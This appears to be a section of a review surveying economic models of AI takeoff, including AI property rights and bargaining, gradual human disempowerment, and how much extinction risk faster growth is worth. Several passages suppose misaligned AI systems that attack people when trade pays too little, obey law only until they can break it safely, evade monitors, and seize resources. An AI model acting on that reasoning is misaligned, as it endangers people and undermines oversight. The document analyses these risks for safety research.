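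However, courts could enforce smaller bargains. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Each exchange would leave both sides slightly better off, and a long series of them could be worth more to either side than a victory that ended trade. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights corporations already have to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. They think political rights such as voting are probably unnecessary. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it.

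Suppose an attack would give an AI a net gain of 30, while trade with people gives it 4 a year. If the AI values next year's gains at 90% of this year's, trading forever is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, so the AI stays peaceful. If people become less useful and the yearly gain falls to 1, trade is worth only 10, and the AI attacks.

For this reason, Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to systems of roughly human-level power, with wide margins on either side. They think the most powerful systems "may simply not need anything from humans" and may run no risk by attacking them. But they don't put every superintelligent system in that group, because people might remain useful to AI long after it surpassed them.

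AI companies would probably oppose a law that let AIs hold property, at least until they feared their own systems enough to want a truce. A company now keeps everything its AI earns, and under the law the AI could keep some of it.

### Why compromise might be cheaper than takeover

Matthew Barnett, a sceptic of a long software explosion, doubts that AI systems would usually want to attack people, even once people had become weak. Weak people would be easy to defeat, but they would also pose little threat and own little worth stealing. AI systems could become far richer than people by selling their work, without the risks of a takeover. They would also have reason to protect property rights, because every AI will one day be obsolete, and if it had helped to rob people, newer systems might rob it in the same way.

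On this view, people's share of the economy could become tiny without making them poor. If they owned 0.01% of an economy a million times larger than today's, they would own 100 times as much as they do now. Barnett does not think such a future should count as a catastrophe. He does worry about wars among AI systems, which could harm people enormously even if no side targeted them.

His argument is strongest if many AI systems with different aims hold power and none of them can win outright. It is weaker if the systems could act together, because they could then divide up human property while still protecting one another's. Misaligned systems might also obey the law only until they had enough power to break it safely. A small human share makes theft less attractive unless it includes something AI systems badly want. Cities, farmland and power stations could be worth more to them than anything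 people produced there.

### A bargain that leaves people worse off than before

A person who hands a robber their wallet is better off than if they had refused and been shot, but worse off than if they had never met the robber. Mohseni applies this distinction to people and AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. For people, that could be much less than they had before AI.

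The model divides one unit of resources between people and AI. If people get a share x, their welfare is

1 − e^(−sx)

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, which gives a welfare of 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them to reach the same welfare, since 10 × 0.1 is again 1.

How much an AI that cares nothing for people would concede depends on two quantities. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human cooperation. The cost of conflict, γ, is the fraction of its full output that people could make it lose if bargaining failed. The AI would rather end the relationship than give people more than

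(1 − θ) + γ

The first term is the value of human cooperation to the AI, and the second is the damage the AI avoids by reaching a deal. The table applies this to the case where people need a tenth of resources, and assumes that keeping human workers and institutions going takes no more than 2%.

| AI's independence (θ) | Cost people can impose (γ) | Upper limit on the human share | Can people match their old welfare? |
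|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | Yes |
| 95% | 0 | 5% | No |
| 95% | 8% | 13% | Yes |
| 100% | 8% | 8% | No |
| 100% | 15% | 15% | Yes |

A fully independent AI that does not care about people therefore leaves them as well off as before only if they can reduce its output by more than a tenth. Even then, the AI would do better if people did not exist, so Mohseni does not count the arrangement as mutually beneficial.

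People may also get much less than the upper limit. Suppose a failed bargain would leave them with half their old welfare. An AI that could dictate terms would offer just enough to match that, about 4% of resources. They would accept peacefully, but they would be half as well off as before AI. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. Some division of resources benefited both sides in 62% of the combinations, but an uncaring AI agreed to such a division in only 37%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities.

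Growth affects both sides of the condition, the share of an AI's output that people can destroy and the share of resources they need. If people can destroy 20 units of output, that is 20% of the output of an AI that produces 100 units, but only 2% for one that produces 1,000. If people can meanwhile use resources 100 times as productively, they need just 1% of them, so 2% still meets the condition. Mohseni's pessimism therefore depends on AI output outgrowing both the damage people can do and the reduction in the resources needed to support them. Mohseni argues that this is likely, because people will always need some land, food and energy, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use any amount.

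Barnett's best reply is that an AI might leave people alone, in which case they would lose nothing if bargaining failed. Mohseni accepts this but points out that people could end up worse off without any violence if AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials.

An AI that cared about people would concede more. If it could produce 100 units of what it wants by using all the resources, leaving people a tenth of those resources would reduce its output by 10 units and raise human welfare by 0.63. It would do this only if it put at least 94% of the weight on human welfare and the rest on its own goal. If it could produce only 10 units, the minimum would be 61%. The percentages depend on the units, but the required weight keeps rising with the AI's output unless supporting people also takes fewer resources.

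### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage

Salib and Goldstein base their hope that people will remain useful partly on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI with a robot body can design 100 circuits or cook 10 meals, while a person can design one circuit or cook one meal. The AI gives up ten circuits for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. If the person cooks a meal in exchange for five circuits, both gain.

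Human wages depend on how scarce AI is. Say an AI can make 100 circuits or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can cook one meal. If circuits sell for $10 each, an hour of the AI's time is worth $1,000 and each meal it cooks costs $100 in lost circuit sales, so a human cook could earn up to $100 an hour. But if an hour of AI time costs only $2 in chips and electricity, companies will keep adding AI systems until the price of an hour approaches $2. A robot-cooked meal then costs about 20 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that for an hour's cooking. The cook can still gain from trade, but might not earn enough to eat.

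The economics writer Noah Smith's case for well-paid human work, which Mohseni discusses, depends on the total amount of AI staying limited. Smith makes an exception if energy can be turned into computing, because it could then be profitable to starve people and use the energy for more AI. The United States similarly lost most of its horses once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though horses surely still had a comparative advantage in some jobs.

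In Mohseni's model, comparative advantage means only that θ is below 1. If human work adds 3% to AI output but people need 10% of resources to regain their old welfare, they cannot regain it by working. They may not even receive the 3%, because when several identical groups can supply the same work, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A group that alone controls something AI needs, such as chip factories, is in a much better position. In one of Mohseni's examples, a group with such control that makes up 5% of the population stays above its old welfare until AI is 92% independent, even if AI does not care about people at all. The rest of the population needs AI to care about them long before AI reaches that level of independence.

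### Keeping generous systems from losing out

Assadi's argument about evolution among digital minds suggests that even a good bargain might not last, because AI systems that give less to people can use the savings to multiply. Mohseni works out how much punishment would prevent this. Suppose well-aligned systems leave people a share xₐ of resources and misaligned ones leave them nothing. If monitors catch a misaligned system with probability q and take a fraction σ of its resources, misaligned systems spread whenever

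σq < xₐ

If well-aligned systems leave people 10% and the penalty is half of a system's resources, monitors must catch at least a fifth of offenders. A court could impose the penalty, but developers can also do so by retiring a system, and customers by abandoning it.

If AI systems do the monitoring, detection gets worse as misaligned systems spread among the monitors. Suppose monitors would catch 80% of offenders if all the monitors were aligned. Misaligned systems then die out if they make up less than 75% of the population, and take over if they make up more. If offenders become better at hiding and fully aligned monitors would catch only 25%, the threshold falls to 20%. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. That would be difficult if AI became so capable that only other AI systems could understand what it was doing.

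Laws could set such penalties, but someone has to enforce them. If AI systems do, people depend on those systems having good values or deterring one another. Hanson's approach therefore makes good values less important in most AI systems, but probably not in those with ultimate control over enforcement.

### How people could lose influence without force

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI ever breaks the law or seeks power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and less visibly because these systems need human work and thought to function. In the US, about 60% of output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. A person can buy coffee because thousands of others earn money by growing, shipping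 and serving it, and because someone will pay for that person's work too.

If AI takes over the work, companies no longer need people as workers and, as wages disappear, need them less as customers. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to faster rivals. Young people have less reason to spend years learning skills that AI may soon have, which makes AI even harder to do without. Governments that raise most of their money from AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens. These changes can reinforce each other. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend the money lobbying against limits on it.

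Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming. Relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment. If people's wealth starts at 100 and grows by 5% a year, while the wealth that AI systems control starts at 1 and grows by 30% a year, AI systems will control more wealth than people after 22 years.

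| Year | People's wealth | Wealth AI systems control | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 265 | 190 | 58% |
| 30 | 432 | 2,620 | 14% |
| 40 | 704 | 36,119 | 2% |

After 40 years people have seven times as much money and can buy far more of anything that factories can produce without limit. But if the price of land rises in line with total wealth, they can afford only about 2% as much land as at the start. Barnett's optimism about a small share of a huge economy therefore holds for goods that become cheap, but not for necessities that stay scarce.

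The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose could make war less likely and speed up this process, because AI systems could legally accumulate property. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AI systems would use contracts to gain power, but think that if the rights affected this danger at all, they would more likely reduce it.

### Ownership, votes and redistribution

Hanson argues that people who lose their wages can live on what they own. This works for people who own shares or land, but many own little of either. Owners could also keep their income but lose influence if they leave every investment decision to AI because it decides better. And their income depends on courts and governments that AI systems may come to run.

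Voters could instead tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which traces a path from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive, likewise concludes that much of the response must be to meet those people's needs. With such payments, people could survive without wages, but they would not regain the power to withhold their work, so the payments would last only as long as governments chose to continue them. Mohseni notes that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to those citizens.

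That tendency has exceptions. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. Retired people also keep their pensions and property, although few employers need their labor. But retirees can vote, have children who care about them, and live among younger people who expect to grow old themselves. AI systems might share only the last of these reasons to protect people who no longer work, if they expect newer systems to replace them.

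Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like theirs for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while society changes around it. For example, mass unemployment could lead voters to restrict AI while their votes still counted, or cause unrest that halted investment. Either would give people another chance to act, though a country that restricted AI on its own might fall behind its rivals.

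Public ownership of AI companies, constitutional rights to an income and limits on AI control of courts would be easier to establish while the economy still needed human workers. The speed of takeoff therefore matters even if no one fights. At the growth rates in the table, people would have more than 20 years before AI systems controlled half of all wealth, but they would have less than five if AI wealth tripled every year.

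## How economists weigh faster growth against the risk of catastrophe

A slower takeoff would give people more time to protect their influence and correct flawed AI systems, but it would delay higher incomes and new medicines. Some economists weigh these benefits and losses in a single measure of welfare and ask how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. The answer depends mainly on how much people value extra income compared with staying alive.

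### Jones's dilemma

Charles Jones, whose equation underlies most takeoff models, posed the question in a working paper that a journal published in 2024. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it until

value of a year of life = growth rate / annual risk

where the left-hand side is measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the value starts at about 6. The right-hand side is 10. As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to further consumption, and at 10 they should stop.

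How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so welfare can't rise above a certain level however rich people become. With γ at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

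Jones says he made up the 1% figure. At 2%, the right-hand side falls to 5, and the average American should never start using the AI. Poorer people might still want to use it. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, so by the same rule they would use the AI for about five years.

### Why longer lives matter more than higher incomes

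In Jones's second model, the risk comes all at once when people adopt AI, and AI can also reduce deaths from other causes. With γ at 2 and his other assumptions, welfare is

7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

where m is the annual death rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The 7 is the ceiling on one year's welfare, and 0.01 is the rate at which he discounts the future after allowing for births.

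Without AI, the death rate is 1% and growth is 2%, so welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10% and people survive, welfare is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. Adopting AI is therefore worthwhile if the risk of extinction is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

| If people survive | Welfare | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325 | – |
| 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 350 | 7.1% |
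| Half the death rate, 2% growth | 438 | 26% |
| Half the death rate, 10% growth | 458 | 29% |

Jones does not report the fourth case, but it can be calculated from his formula. Higher consumption soon brings utility close to its ceiling, whereas halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and each extra year is worth almost as much as the ones before. Even with γ at 3, the acceptable risk is 26.5% if AI halves the death rate and raises growth to 10%, compared with 1.9% if it only raises growth.

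In a survey that Jones cites in a later paper, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Both figures are above the 4.9% limit for faster growth alone and far below the 29% limit that includes longer lives. Whether the risk is worth taking could therefore depend on the medical benefits, but Jones probably overstates them by assuming that the death rate would otherwise stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate after 50 years anyway, the 29% limit falls to about 20%.

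Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower Jones's limit on acceptable extinction risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical benefits, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse would accept less risk.

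### From abundance to delayed extinction

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner include disasters that happen long after AI takes over. They consider the probabilities that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), and that an initially aligned AI cannot be corrected when its goals later prove wrong (p₄). The probability of doom is

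p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four are 50%, the result is 19%. Values of 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% give almost the same result, but people then have a 70% chance of keeping control of transformative AI, compared with 25% in the first case.

The best outcome is abundance under an AI that shares human goals and accepts correction. The worst is immediate extinction, because the AI takes the resources people need and uses them for something else. Extinction could also come later, for example if side effects of rapid growth build up, or if the AI stops working after people come to depend on it.

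Growiec and Prettner give two reasons to expect a takeover. The economic reason is the competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI, which also drives gradual disempowerment. The technical reason is that they expect current training methods to produce systems that pursue reward by any means, protect themselves and acquire resources.

They also argue that explosive growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would hold back an otherwise automated economy. After a takeover, output grows as fast as the stock of computing hardware and robots, which they estimate at 20–30% a year based on past progress in chips. Without a takeover, growth stays at 1.75% in their calculation. The calculation omits one of their own scenarios, in which people keep control of transformative AI and the economy grows somewhat faster than today. Including it would make a takeover look less attractive.

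In their preferred case, γ is 1.5, growth is 30% and the discount rate is 3% a year. A planner acting for humanity would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 0.28%, or certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. These limits are equivalent because, at a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 counts for about 0.28% of the total. If the danger kept rising with consumption, the planner would never build the AI.

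The conclusion reverses if γ is 1 or less, because welfare then has no upper limit. The table shows the highest acceptable immediate risk in their model, and what that risk would be if a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model.

| γ | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Limit with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
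| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The very low limits on risk come mostly from an implausibly high value of life. Growiec and Prettner set welfare at zero when people can barely survive, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, bare survival would cost less than a dollar a year. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million. At a more ordinary value of life, their model still supports caution, but not the claim that AI must be almost perfectly safe.

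Neither model estimates how likely a catastrophe is. Both give a limit on acceptable risk to compare with an estimate from elsewhere, and published estimates range from almost zero to almost 100%.

### How much to spend on safety

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption people would give up to remove the risk entirely. With γ at 1, growth of 30% and a 3% discount rate, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At that growth rate, the remaining eighth would exceed today's total consumption after about seven years, so the sacrifice is less drastic than it sounds. Even for a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years, people would give up about a quarter of their consumption.

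These figures measure what complete safety would be worth, but no one can buy complete safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) allows for spending that is only partly effective. He compares the problem to Covid-19, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

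In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending to reduce that risk can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP a year, though it is zero in a third of them.

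The 15.8% figure conflicts with another number in the paper. Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158%. The model appears to measure the value of life in single years of consumption and the cost of safety in ten-year periods. With the same unit for both, 15.8% would be the right amount to spend on a 10% risk instead of a 1% risk. The right amount would be 8.3% for a 5% risk and zero for a 1% risk. The simulations have the same problem.

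Large spending on safety is therefore justified if the risk is as high as the median researcher in the survey believes and safety work is as effective as Jones assumes, though his assumption is a guess. If the first few billion dollars achieved much more than later spending, some spending would be worthwhile even at a 1% risk.

### What a delay is worth

Jones's 2023 model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, but his formula can be used to value it. Suppose γ is 2 and the risk today is 1%. If AI would only raise growth to 10%, waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by at least 0.18 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the reduction has to be at least 0.64 points, because people who die during the delay miss the chance of a much longer life.

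Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes far larger medical benefits and counts only people who are already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. This is the break-even point only for average lifespan, and a person could reasonably refuse such a gamble. Discounting future years at 3% lowers the break-even risk to about 44%.

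Even with such large benefits, a short delay can save lives. In a hypothetical population of 1,000, 2.5% of people die each year, and an AI launch would kill everyone with a probability that safety research reduces over time.

| Launch after | Still alive | Risk at launch | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1,000 | 20% | 800 |
| 1 year | 975 | 15% | 829 |
| 2 years | 951 | 12% | 837 |
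| 3 years | 927 | 11% | 825 |

The best time to launch is after two years, when another year of research would save fewer people than would die of ordinary causes in that year. Most of the delays Bostrom calculates are shorter than ten years, but he notes that much longer delays can be best for someone who also counts everyone who might live in the future.

Delay helps only if people use it to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that needs 18 months to develop top-level AI at full speed and can delay by up to 12 months before a rival catches up. To keep the monthly risk below a set limit, safety research must make the final system about 57 times less dangerous. If the company used all its computing power for safety, this would take about 17 months at the assumed productivity. At half that productivity, it would take 34 months, which is longer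 than the 30 months available.

Gan shows that the company could meet both limits by doing only safety research first and developing AI afterwards, though he does not claim that this order is always best, since later safety research may be more productive. The company's computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts development a year late, it can do the same work with an eighth of its chips instead of half, which leaves more for safety research. With a plan of this kind, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Slowing down without doing more safety research could increase the danger, because risky systems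 would be in use for longer.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for speeding up instead. Richer societies care more about safety relative to further growth, so faster growth could shorten the period in which humanity is able to destroy itself but does too little to prevent it. This argument is persuasive for dangers that recur every year, such as nuclear war, but weaker for a danger that comes from building the AI itself, since moving faster still involves building it.

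### Competition without a planner

Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, asks what a single planner should do, but several companies and states are developing AI. Suppose a company thinks its own system would have a 10% chance of causing extinction and a rival's would have a 20% chance. If the rival will not stop, and whichever system is finished first prevents the other from being built, the company can expect to lower the chance of extinction from 20% to 10% by finishing first. A single planner who accepted at most a 5% chance of extinction would stop both projects.

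*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which the competitors who worry most about extinction, and about their rivals' weaker precautions, have the strongest incentive to race. A planner would launch AI only if the benefits exceeded the expected damage to all competitors combined.

Growiec and Prettner suggest that the political leaders and heads of AI companies who make these decisions may also be unusually willing to take risks. They might act as if γ were 1 or less, while most people have a higher value. Jones points out that AI companies impose large risks on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.
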